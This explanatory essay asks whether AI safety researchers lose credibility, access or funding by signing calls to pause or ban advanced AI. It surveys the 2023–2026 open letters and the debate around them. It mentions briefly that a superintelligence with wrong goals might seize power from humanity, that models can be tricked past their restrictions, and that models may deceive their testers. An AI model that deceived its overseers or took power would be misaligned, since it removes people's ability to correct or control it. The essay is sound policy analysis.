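# Do calls to ban or pause advanced AI cost safety researchers their standing in machine learning?

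## What researchers have called for, and what standing means

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Some work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Others work on testing, security or policy. Since 2023, some have publicly asked companies and governments to pause development of the most capable systems or ban part of it, while others who share their fears have declined to sign such appeals.

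One reason some researchers decline to call for a halt is that they worry colleagues in machine learning will stop taking them seriously. Safety research is a small part of that field, whose methods are used to build the systems a halt would cover. Some advocates of a halt believe that open calls instead made it easier for people to admit a fear that many held privately. Others think researchers should describe the danger and leave the remedy to someone else. How a call for a halt affects a researcher's career is a separate question from whether a halt is wise.

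### Why some researchers want a halt, and whom they depend on

The case for a halt starts from how engineers build current AI. As Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, nobody writes a modern system's behaviour line by line. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what the system is aiming at or how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Developers still cannot stop users from tricking models into forbidden outputs, which Scher and colleagues take as a sign that developers will not solve the harder version of the problem in time.

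The harder version concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might take power from humanity permanently, leaving no chance to correct the mistake. Even people who want to stop differ widely in their estimates of the danger. At the high end, the research leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Scher and colleagues work, puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively and soon. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance would be reason enough to stop. They want the halt to be global because they expect that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

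A person can accept much of this and still reject a halt, for instance because they think alignment research can keep pace with AI development or that nobody could enforce the rules. Many safety researchers hold this view. Whatever their views on a halt, safety researchers have to work with people who do not want to stop.

Safety researchers need machine learning academics, who review their papers and sit on hiring committees. They also need access to the models, because much of their work consists of experiments on the newest systems. The frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, decide who may run them and how. *After the Award* (2026), a study of how academics get access to frontier AI, covers ten access programmes, six of them run by OpenAI or Anthropic. Outside testers usually work through the same interface as paying customers, and deeper access "remains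 dependent on developer discretion", according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that even evaluators whose results the companies use typically get limited access, technical information and time.

Standing also matters for funding, because a safety researcher who falls out with one or two of the largest funders has few other places to apply. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists $409 million of 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. That is about 70% of the bulletin's 2025 column, although some of the money may appear there twice. Longview Philanthropy, next on the list that year, directed $60 million. An earlier edition of the bulletin reported that nearly all the big funders had been in the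 field for a long time and that AI's rising fame had brought in few new ones.

### The four statements

Most of the argument about standing refers to four public texts. They ask for quite different things.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose cofounders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, organised the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and was published a week later. Its signatories asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include every major developer and be verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules.

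The Future of Life Institute's open letter made a narrow request that covered a handful of companies. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that the letter did not imply a "pause or ban on all AI research and development". Fortune (2023) still put "6 month ban" in the web address of its launch-day story.

More than 1,100 people had signed by then, including Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Quebec institute Mila and one of the most cited computer scientists alive. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), wrote to 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the more apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice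 University, "disagreed with almost every line". People signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse for caution. The sample is small and self-selected, but it is enough to show that a signature is a poor guide to what the signer thinks. Colleagues who judge a researcher by the letter may therefore be wrong about the researcher's views.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, followed with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no policy. The organisers wanted to make it common knowledge that many experts took the risk seriously, since people found it difficult to say so.

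Leaving the remedy out of the extinction statement changed who signed. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio and many other professors. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, noted that many leading figures had not signed the pause letter; Altman had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained that in a longer text "people might object to small details". Meyer's less generous explanation was that company heads could sign because the sentence committed them to nothing. The two explanations could both be true. The signatories of the extinction statement made a frightening claim about AI without asking anyone to stop, so the statement is a rough point of comparison for the pause letter.

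On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than it had in 2023. Its Superintelligence Statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. It sets no time limit. The signatories were also a much broader group than in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's repost of its launch release, names Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton beside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The institute says researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too. More than 2,000 people had signed on the first day, and the institute has since counted 134,015 on its site.

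The signatories disagree on whether the text they signed calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a leading safety researcher, wrote in a comment that The Daily Beast carried in full, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it could cause human extinction. Tegmark said in the launch release that "experts want to ban it". Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney who also signed, described the text in Asia Times as a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban".

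Russell has a point, because hardly anyone calls drug approval a ban on drugs, even though it keeps each medicine off the market until its maker has shown it to be safe. But the comparison covers only the condition about scientific consensus. The condition about public support would keep even a perfectly safe system illegal for as long as the public disliked it. And a safety requirement that nobody could meet for decades would affect a company in much the same way as a ban. If "ban" means any legal prohibition on developing a class of AI, including one that lawmakers can lift later, the statement asks for a ban. A signatory may sincerely deny that, but a colleague who has seen only the headlines will probably not hear the denial.

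Critics, including the policy analyst Dean Ball, also objected that the text gave no details, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The writer Scott Alexander defended short statements of consensus as a way to get people working on the details. Scher and colleagues have since proposed a detailed agreement, led by the United States and China, that would outlaw any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so training it again would be illegal. They would also restrict some machine learning research, as narrowly as possible, because better algorithms can substitute for larger training runs. They cite nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents. Most people who signed the 2025 statement have endorsed nothing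 so specific. Still, machine learning professors who read the proposal will see that a colleague might want to outlaw part of their field, which is an unusual thing to ask of the people who review that colleague's papers.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier developers published the latest text, *Pacing the Frontier*, with support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as The Standard reported in *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI progress without stopping it, and the employees did not ask for it to begin. Stan (2026) wrote in *1,134 AI staff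 ask the US for a way to pace AI*, "It is not a call to stop." Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

Some signatories want more than the statement requests. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented beside it that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Others signed this milder request but had not signed a call for prohibition. One was Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI and is on the launch-day list that akrolsmir (2026) copied to GitHub in *Pacing the Frontier*. A warm reception for this statement would therefore not show that it is safe to call for a ban, since its signatories did not call for one.

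### Credibility, access and support

A researcher's standing in this dispute consists of credibility, access and support. Credibility is how much others believe what the researcher says about a technical result or the size of a risk. Access is what others let the researcher use or attend, such as a company's unreleased model, a conference panel or a meeting with officials. Support is whether others fund the work through a salary or a grant.

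The audiences are academic machine learning, the frontier developers, and funders together with policy groups. Roughly, academics grant credibility, companies grant access and funders grant support, but these roles overlap. Universities also support researchers by paying salaries, and Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. People also move between the audiences. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed the extinction statement as Berkeley professors and Pacing the Frontier as vice presidents at Meta and Google.

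The same signature can also help a researcher with one audience and hurt them with another. Tallinn, who cofounded the organisation behind the pause letter, also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and his stated priorities for it include speed limits on AI and off-switches. An applicant to that fund has little reason to hide support for restrictions, but the same support might count against them at a company that sells AI. Anyone who says that calls for a ban damage researchers' standing therefore has to specify what the researchers lost and with whom.

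### The missing comparison

Suppose a researcher who studies deception in language models signs the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025. In 2024, a frontier developer had invited her to test a model before its release, but in 2026 it doesn't invite her. Someone at the company may have seen her name on the list and decided not to invite her. Or the company may have cut its number of outside testers or given cyberattacks priority over deception that year, or her one friend on the testing team may have left. She couldn't tell which from the lack of an invitation alone.

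To measure how signing a call for a ban or pause affected a researcher's standing, we would need to know how she would have fared that year had she not signed. Nobody can observe that, and each substitute can mislead. Comparing her with colleagues who did not sign is risky because people choose whether to sign. Hinton, an emeritus professor, risks little by signing, while a postdoc on the job market risks a lot. If the researchers who expect punishment stay silent, those who sign will seem to do fine, and the harm to standing will look smaller than it is. It could instead look larger than it is if the people most willing to sign were already on bad terms with the companies. Comparing her own career before and after signing is also difficult because so much else changed so quickly between 2023 and 2026.

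Investigators could get closer to measuring the effect by showing reviewers or hiring committees the same research profile, with some copies noting that the researcher signed a call for a ban or pause, and comparing the ratings. This would measure credibility in an imagined case rather than actual lost jobs or refused grants, but almost no study of the effect comes even that close. Most of the evidence is what people predicted would happen to signatories and what some signatories say happened to them. Personal accounts are useful, particularly when a company or funder gave its reasons at the time, but a signatory could give one in good faith and be wrong about the cause.

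## The view that calls for a ban damage researchers' standing

Many people who say that calls for a ban or pause damage researchers' standing also think that AI is dangerous. They want safety researchers to keep working with AI developers, and they expect a public campaign against the developers to end that cooperation. Scott Alexander made the best-known version of this case in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2022, seven months before the pause letter.

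### An alliance with the people who build AI

Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as members of a single "fossil fuel community" who go to the same parties and sometimes take each other's jobs. He wrote that AI already worked this way. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest companies working on capabilities (making AI more powerful). People worried about safety had also helped start AI companies. Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, had written his PhD thesis on superintelligence, and Anthropic's founders were safety researchers who had left OpenAI.

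The research group AI Impacts added, in a follow-up also called *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, that both groups want a technological utopia in the long run. Oil executives and Greenpeace share no such goal. A safety researcher who calls for a pause is therefore asking friends to postpone a future that she wants too. They might forgive that more easily than a demand to give it up, or they might take it more personally.

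In Alexander's account, safety researchers gained a lot from being on good terms with the companies. The companies paid for safety teams that did good work, and gave those teams the latest models. The companies' managers listened to outside ideas, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and might one day help draft regulation. Demis Hassabis sometimes said that he might slow DeepMind down as it neared superintelligence. Safety researchers might lose all of this if they "declared war" on the companies.

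Alexander also thought that a campaign of shaming would hit the wrong companies. The ones to slow down would be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff cared what safety researchers thought, and less careful rivals would catch up. He asked, using invented dates, whether his readers would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044.

Alexander predicted all of these losses before any large campaign had taken place, and he hedged with "maybe" and "might". He objected to hostility more than to regulation, since he hoped that safety advocates and the companies would write rules together. He also wasn't fully committed to the case. In September 2022 he said he had meant the essay, also titled *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, as an overview of different opinions. By March 2023 people were citing him as an authority against slowing AI, and in *Open Thread 268*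 he wrote "I'm not against it" and asked them to stop.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who surveys machine learning researchers about the future of AI, had already objected to the idea that pushing for slower progress means "defecting" (the game theory term for betraying a cooperating partner) against AI researchers. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argued that AI researchers presumably do not want to destroy the world and that about half of those surveyed were more pessimistic than she was, so someone who asks for caution is on their side. She also argued that nobody has a moral right to endanger everyone else, so asking researchers to slow down does not betray them.

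Grace granted that people at the companies might react badly. But she thought safety researchers should then say "we might get punished" and stop talking about betrayal, because that talk could itself do harm. Safety researchers who call a campaign for caution a betrayal may teach AI researchers to see it as one, just as your partner may reasonably start to mind your evenings with friends if you describe each one as cheating. She also asked why the campaigners had to be safety researchers, when many other people have a stake in the outcome.

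Grace's reply is convincing about the morality, but a researcher can lose access to a model even if she has betrayed no one. Grace does weaken Alexander's argument by showing that the harm to researchers may vary. If hostility depends partly on how safety researchers describe what they are doing, those who predict it may be helping to cause it. The word "punished" also raises an awkward question about the alliance, because a safety researcher who can test a company's models only as long as she never asks the company to stop is less independent than she looks.

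### Lost goodwill

A researcher who calls for a halt wants to stop, at least for a while, work that some of her colleagues love and earn their living from. They may resent that even if they admire her research. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected that an attempt to slow AI through regulation would fail and would leave AI researchers thinking of safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Alexander feared that AI researchers would come to see safety researchers the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a faction out to destroy their way of life. He thought that in 2022 most AI researchers outside the safety field were neutral or mildly positive about it, so the field had some goodwill to lose.

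Byrnes and Alexander were both making predictions. If they were right, colleagues should have become less friendly towards signatories after 2023, offering them fewer invitations to collaborate and fewer friendly introductions at companies. But a general decline could have many causes, so it matters more which colleagues changed. Suppose two professors learn that a colleague has signed the Superintelligence Statement. One trains large language models, and the other builds small models that read X-rays. If resentment over threatened work is the cause, the first professor should react more strongly, because a ban might affect his work and would probably never affect the other's. He should also react more strongly to that signature than to one on the extinction statement, whose signatories did not ask anyone to stop. If both professors react the same way to both statements, resentment is probably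 not the explanation.

### Lost credibility

A researcher can also lose credibility with someone who bears her no ill will. Suppose she signs a call for a halt and a colleague thinks the evidence is far too weak to justify such a drastic step. He may decide that she is a poor judge of evidence and trust her results a little less the next time she reports that a model deceived its testers.

Some critics attacked the pause letter as misleading about AI's dangers. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of the newsletter AI Snake Oil, agreed that misinformation, effects on jobs and safety were real risks, "but not in the way the letter implies". *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports "deeply-felt criticism" from many people in AI policy and governance, and describes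 an emerging conflict of identity between people most concerned about AI's present effects on society and those most concerned about powerful future systems.

It is hard to tell how much these reactions were to the demand for a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to how the signatories described the risks, and might have objected just as much without the call for a pause. The extinction statement drew similar complaints two months later, although it did not call for a pause.

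In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, was sympathetic to the letter, but his biggest worry was that it set the burden of proof too high. It called for developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive, which he considered close to a ban in practice. He would have asked for certainty that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk. He also saw little chance that the next model would threaten humanity, and valued the pause mainly as practice for coordinating later. A sceptical machine learning professor who read the letter could easily have concluded that its signatories believed something much more alarming than Mowshowitz did.

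In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026, Amodei argues that people who demanded too much damaged the whole cause. He tells readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and any "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. When public worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, he writes, some of the least sensible people got the most attention, often through sensational social media posts. Their language sounded like religion or science fiction, and they "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. The issue became culturally polarised and then gridlocked, he writes, and by 2025 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, even though the danger was closer than in 2023.

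Amodei therefore wanted people to advocate limited rules while looking for evidence that might support stronger ones. He thought there was a decent chance that "much more significant action" would eventually be warranted. In September 2026, he called for a slowdown himself.

Unlike Alexander, Amodei was describing something he believed had already happened. Politicians did turn towards AI's opportunities, but the claim that the advocates caused this is his interpretation. He neither named the advocates nor pointed to an official who changed course because of them. He also has a stake in the matter, since a halt would stop the company he runs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, described the essay as partly "a novella-length marketing message", though he did not accuse Amodei of insincerity.

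Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, rejected Amodei's explanation as a "false narrative". He attributed the backlash mainly to a coordinated effort by people with power and money at stake. He added that many people thought the warnings were overblown because time had passed without a catastrophe. He regarded "quasi-religious" as a smear that let Amodei lower the status of more worried people without answering their arguments. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom he held responsible for much of the backlash, had called AI the "Philosopher's Stone", and nobody on the worried side had lately said anything so religious.

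Mowshowitz conceded that advocates had made mistakes, including the pause letter and some proposed laws that would have covered models too small to matter. But he thought that most advocates had been extraordinarily restrained, and he warned that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying." He added that Anthropic had used the argument for narrowly targeted rules to oppose rules that already fit that description, such as SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models.

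Amodei's essay partly supports Mowshowitz. Near the end, Amodei complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even the modest measures Anthropic proposed, such as controls on chip exports, and he blames the trillions of dollars to be made from AI. If that money is enough to defeat modest proposals, the extreme ones explain less of the opposition. A defender of Amodei could answer that extreme advocates had by then made policymakers less receptive to every proposal, including the modest ones. In any case, the backlash Amodei describes was among policymakers. He observes that the public still seemed very concerned, and he offers no evidence about whether machine learning professors came to trust their colleagues' experiments less.

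If excessive demands reduce a researcher's credibility, reviewers who know that an author signed a call for a halt should rate her paper lower than reviewers who don't know. The penalty should also shrink as evidence of danger builds up, so a researcher who asked for a halt in 2023 should have lost more credibility than one who asked in late 2026. Resentment should fade less, because a colleague whose work would stop has as much to lose when the evidence is strong as when it is weak.

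### Guilt by association

The argument made in Amodei's defense is that extreme advocates made things harder for moderate ones. This assumes that people outside the field do not tell the two apart, so a researcher who asked for very little, or for nothing, may still be treated like the loudest advocates.

Mowshowitz says he has watched this happen. In 2023 he declined to sign the pause letter, which he considered flawed, but was pleased that someone had published it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz (2025) retracted that approval: "This was a mistake. I was wrong." He now believed the letter had weakened the effect of the better extinction statement. He also wrote that opponents had spent years using the letter as "a club with which to browbeat or mock anyone" who suggested that future AI might endanger people. They claimed that any such person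 must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one today, which he says is usually untrue.

Mowshowitz follows the AI debate very closely, so his report of what opponents did deserves some weight. His memory of his own opinion is less reliable. Three months later, in his answer to Amodei, he wrote that the pause letter was a mistake "and I said so at the time". At the time, he had written "I am happy it exists" and praised its supporters for not "sitting back to avoid offending the wrong people". If someone with a published record can misremember his own position after three years, the memories of researchers who kept no record should be treated with caution.

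His regret was also limited, because in the same post he said that he had signed the Superintelligence Statement. He thought that the new text left ordinary AI alone and would hardly affect development for years if its critics were right about how distant superintelligence is. The narrower wording did not prevent the confusion, since Mowshowitz reports that Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz thinks that some opponents will use anything against safety researchers, but he did not accept that the researchers should therefore keep quiet. If he is right about those opponents, they would have found something else to use had the pause letter never existed, and the letter did less harm than the regret implies.

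Opponents of a pause could also point to more extreme proposals. On the day that the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter was "asking for too little". He also said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An opponent could then tell a politician that people who want a pause want to bomb data centres. PauseAI, a protest group, once proposed requiring government approval to train models above a certain size, and gave one billion parameters as an example. OpenAI's GPT-2 already had more than a billion parameters, the numbers set during training, in 2019. A researcher who wants a pause only for the most powerful systems might well avoid PauseAI for that reason, but her colleagues may not know that she does.

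Violence is the most extreme case. In 2022 Alexander called violent and illegal acts "the best way to lose 100% of your support immediately". In 2026 police arrested a man over an attack on Sam Altman's home. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and he had written posts about existential risk from AI earlier that year. People who knew the field quickly condemned the violence. His connection to safety researchers was the fear of extinction, which people who signed no call for a ban also share.

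If guilt by association is common, safety researchers who never signed a call for a ban or pause should lose standing too, and suddenly, after events in which they had no part. An investigator who compared signatories with other safety researchers might then find no difference, because both groups had lost the same amount of standing, and might wrongly conclude that the calls did no harm. Refusing to sign would also protect a researcher very little, and most of the harm from signing would fall on her colleagues.

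### Lost recruits

Safety research needs people who understand machine learning, and most of them start out in other work. Alexander pointed out that the AI researchers who might join were undergraduates, graduate students, academics and people on open-source projects. If they came to see safety researchers as a hostile faction, a few might still join, but they would be harder to persuade.

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI and disclosed the conflict of interest, developed this worry during a 2023 debate about pausing AI. He described two possible futures for the safety community. In one, it becomes the group that knows most about the newest models. The best young machine learning researchers turn up because it is the place to talk about how the models work, much as programmers gathered in the early days of hacker culture. They build demonstrations for fun and gain a feel for the systems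 that improves their research. When the public eventually demands regulation, many competent and reasonable people are available to staff the institutions.

In Ngo's other scenario, the safety community comes to resemble the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away many of the most competent ones. Members exaggerate the risks of existing models to win popular support, and treat anyone who isn't depressed as not serious. Some oppose useful work, such as research into how models work internally (interpretability), because it might also speed up AI or make a company look responsible. They make it harder for safety researchers to study the models they need, much as some environmentalists obstruct nuclear power. The resulting regulations have many loopholes because the campaigners cared more about making a statement than about the details.

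The scenarios are predictions, and Ngo admitted that he had exaggerated them. But he included two things that he said had already happened. Someone in an AI safety setting had called a friend of his, a machine learning researcher, "worse than Hitler", and some people were hesitating to pay for ChatGPT because they felt it would contribute to the problem. Two anecdotes cannot show how common such behaviour was, and neither involves a call for a ban. They do show how advocacy could drive away recruits even if no outsider ever read an open letter. Newcomers might go elsewhere after being insulted, or after finding that the people who worry most about the models rarely use them. If safety researchers did stop using the newest systems, machine learning academics would have good reason to think less of their work.

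One person who replied to Ngo argued that the outcomes could be reversed. The friendly technical community might make steady progress but too slowly, or speed up the race by drawing talented people into building AI. The activist community might assemble a broad coalition and secure laws and funding, as environmentalists did for clean energy. Ngo agreed that climate activists had succeeded in directing money to renewables, but he doubted that money could speed up alignment research in the same way, because progress is harder to measure and funding is less of a bottleneck. Another person cited research on climate and animal activism in which radical action seemed to draw people towards the mainstream of a movement. Those studies concern the general public, though, and students who hope to build AI for a living may react differently.

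Ngo thought that public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable, and he was not asking people to stop calling for a pause. He wanted advocates to look for approaches that would keep machine learning researchers interested.

Even if calls for a halt drive many recruits away, applications to safety programmes could still rise, because the field has become much better known since 2022. A fall in the share of applicants who already have strong machine learning experience would be a better sign of the effect than a fall in the total. Investigators could also ask students who considered safety research why they chose something else. If Ngo is right, a fair number of them should mention the politics or the mood of the field before the pay.

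## The view that open calls made private worry respectable

Some people who share Alexander's fears about AI think he misjudged the researchers he wanted to keep as allies. In their view, many AI researchers were already alarmed before 2023 but kept quiet because each thought almost no colleagues agreed, and public calls for a halt corrected that mistake. They argue that a researcher who signed one risked less than she feared, because some of the colleagues whose contempt she expected privately agreed with her, and that her signing made it easier for the next person to speak. Grace similarly replied to Alexander that many AI researchers were worried too.

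People who hold this view can admit that speaking out hurts the first few who do it, as long as it hurts each later person less. They also expect the benefit to spread beyond the signatories. A postdoc who has signed nothing may be able to mention extinction in a job talk in 2026 because other people made the subject ordinary in 2023. Comparing signatories with everyone else would not reveal that benefit, or any harm to non-signatories from guilt by association.

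### Why silence can hide agreement

Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a situation in which most people in a group hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most of the others reject it. In a lecture that nobody follows, for example, the lecturer asks for questions and no one raises a hand. Each student is too embarrassed to speak and takes the others' silence as a sign that he is the only one who is lost, which gives him more reason to stay quiet.

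Suppose that 12 of the 20 professors in a machine learning department think AI might escape human control, and each of them guesses that two or three colleagues agree. If six of the 12 sign a public letter, all 20 learn that at least six of them are worried, even if nobody changes their mind about AI. A public letter also reveals more than an anonymous survey would, because each professor can see the names and knows that the others can see them too. This is roughly what game theorists mean by common knowledge. The organisers of the extinction statement wanted to create it, and the introduction to the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* gives its purpose as creating common knowledge of opposition to a rush towards superintelligence.

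But people also keep quiet when they know what their colleagues think. The economist Timur Kuran called misstating what you want because of social pressure "preference falsification", and a whole team can do it even when every member knows what the others believe. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that around 2022, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their staff could publish and post. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity because of concerns about retaliation, remembered policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Employees in that position can learn from an open letter how many colleagues agree with them, but they would still have no protection from their employer.

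Investigators could test the claim by asking researchers, before and after a public call, how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are. If the call corrected a false belief that few colleagues were worried, the guesses about colleagues should rise while researchers' own worry stays about the same. If both rise, researchers have become more worried, perhaps because of the call or a new model. Investigators cannot distinguish these cases if they ask researchers only about their own worry.

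### A hundred researchers

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed how a small push could end a silence or fail to. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. He used a riot as his main example but meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice whose drawbacks grow or shrink as more people make it. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers, and the same presumably goes for signing open letters.

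Suppose 100 researchers are privately worried, and each will speak once a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the one with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

Suppose every threshold except the first rises by one, perhaps because a company has just fired someone over a podcast interview. The thresholds now run 0, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. The first researcher still speaks. The next most willing needs to hear two others and has heard only one, so she waits, and so does everyone after her. Only one of the 100 researchers speaks, although their opinions about AI haven't changed. Granovetter made an even smaller change in his example of a riot. He replaced the one person with threshold 1 with a second person with threshold 2, and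 only one person rioted.

In the final case, one visible supporter joins from outside the group, such as a famous retired professor. The researcher who needed two others now has them and speaks. The next needs three and has three, and so on up to the last, who needs 100 and has the other 99 researchers and the professor. All 100 speak again. If real researchers resemble these, a signature from somebody with little to lose can lead many others to speak.

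The professor can also do harm, because colleagues may find it more embarrassing to join a cause whose best-known supporter seems extreme, which would raise their thresholds. In the original group, everyone would have spoken without him. But if he demands airstrikes on data centres, and each researcher except the first now wants two more people beside her before she speaks, the thresholds become 0, 3, 4 and so on up to 101. The most willing of the other 99 researchers needs three people but sees only two, the first speaker and the professor, so all 99 stay silent even though they agree with him about the danger. If he had raised their thresholds by only one, his own presence would have made up for it and everyone would have spoken. Whether a public call helps therefore depends on how much company it provides and how much it puts people off, and neither Alexander nor his critics measured either.

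Granovetter wrote the process as an equation. If F(x) is the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have acted by step t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops where F(r) = r. The outcome can depend on details that nobody would notice from outside. In a group of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about four end up acting if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly all do if it is 13.

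He concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. Researchers in a department may be worried even if none of them says so. Likewise, a long list of signatures doesn't prove deep conviction, since a person with a threshold of 99 signs only after 99 others have.

Real groups are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, pointed out that Granovetter's original article contained no empirical test and that the people in his model never act on impulse. When they let simulated people occasionally join too early or hold back by chance, a little randomness was enough to get many groups past small gaps between people's thresholds. It could also get a group started when nobody wanted to go first. This somewhat weakens the case that first speakers were crucial. If someone was bound to speak up eventually,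 the people who organised the 2023 letters may have brought forward a conversation that was coming anyway.

In the example, the professor only has to show the others that they are not alone. He could do that by signing the extinction statement, which would probably put off fewer people than a call for a halt. Someone who credits the pause letter in particular therefore needs a further argument. They could argue that the letter came first and made the later extinction statement look moderate, or that worried researchers needed to learn that their colleagues wanted to stop, not merely that they were afraid. The second argument works only if some researchers want a ban but do not say so.

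### People who agreed and did not sign

In the autumn of 2025, the organisers of a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence circulated it privately, mostly among technical safety researchers outside the frontier developers. Some people said they agreed with it but declined to sign. The organisers answered their objections one by one on the forum LessWrong, without saying how many people had raised each one. The reasons people give for not signing a petition are sometimes just a polite way of saying no. But if these people meant what they said, more safety researchers want a ban than the number of signatures on such statements suggests.

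Some did not want to take a public stand. The organisers called this a fair preference and suggested a conditional promise, in which a person agrees to sign once particular people, or a certain number of people, have agreed too. Organisers of the Superintelligence Statement made a similar offer to company employees who feared blowback. This is the best of the replies because it directly addresses the fear of being first. A conditional promise would have brought everyone into Granovetter's stalled riot, because nobody needed more than 99 companions and each person would have had 99. It would not have helped the researchers whose thresholds ran up to 100. The last of them needs one more companion than the group can supply. Without her, the next is also one short, and so on down to the first. Nor does a conditional promise help an employee whose manager would hold the signature against her however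 many others signed.

Others worried that the safety community has limited political capital and would waste it. The organisers replied that the arguments for a ban were strong enough to withstand hostile attention, and that silence would do harm too, because well-funded opponents would go on talking. They compared the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do well if they all go after the stag, but anyone who goes after it alone gets nothing. The point about silence is fair, but the organisers offered no evidence that signing does signers little harm, and their own comparison suggests that it does a lot of harm to people who sign when few others do. A researcher who doubts that others will sign therefore has good reason not to.

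A related idea was to save the capital until after a catastrophe, when politicians might listen. The organisers answered that people can use a crisis well only if they have prepared for it, and that the extinction statement was still useful in conversations two years after it appeared. This is convincing for a statement of what experts believe, which doesn't go out of date quickly, but less so for a demand that companies stop now. One researcher who had signed the pause letter later thought it was a bit premature, and worried that early calls could use up the political will needed for a later pause.

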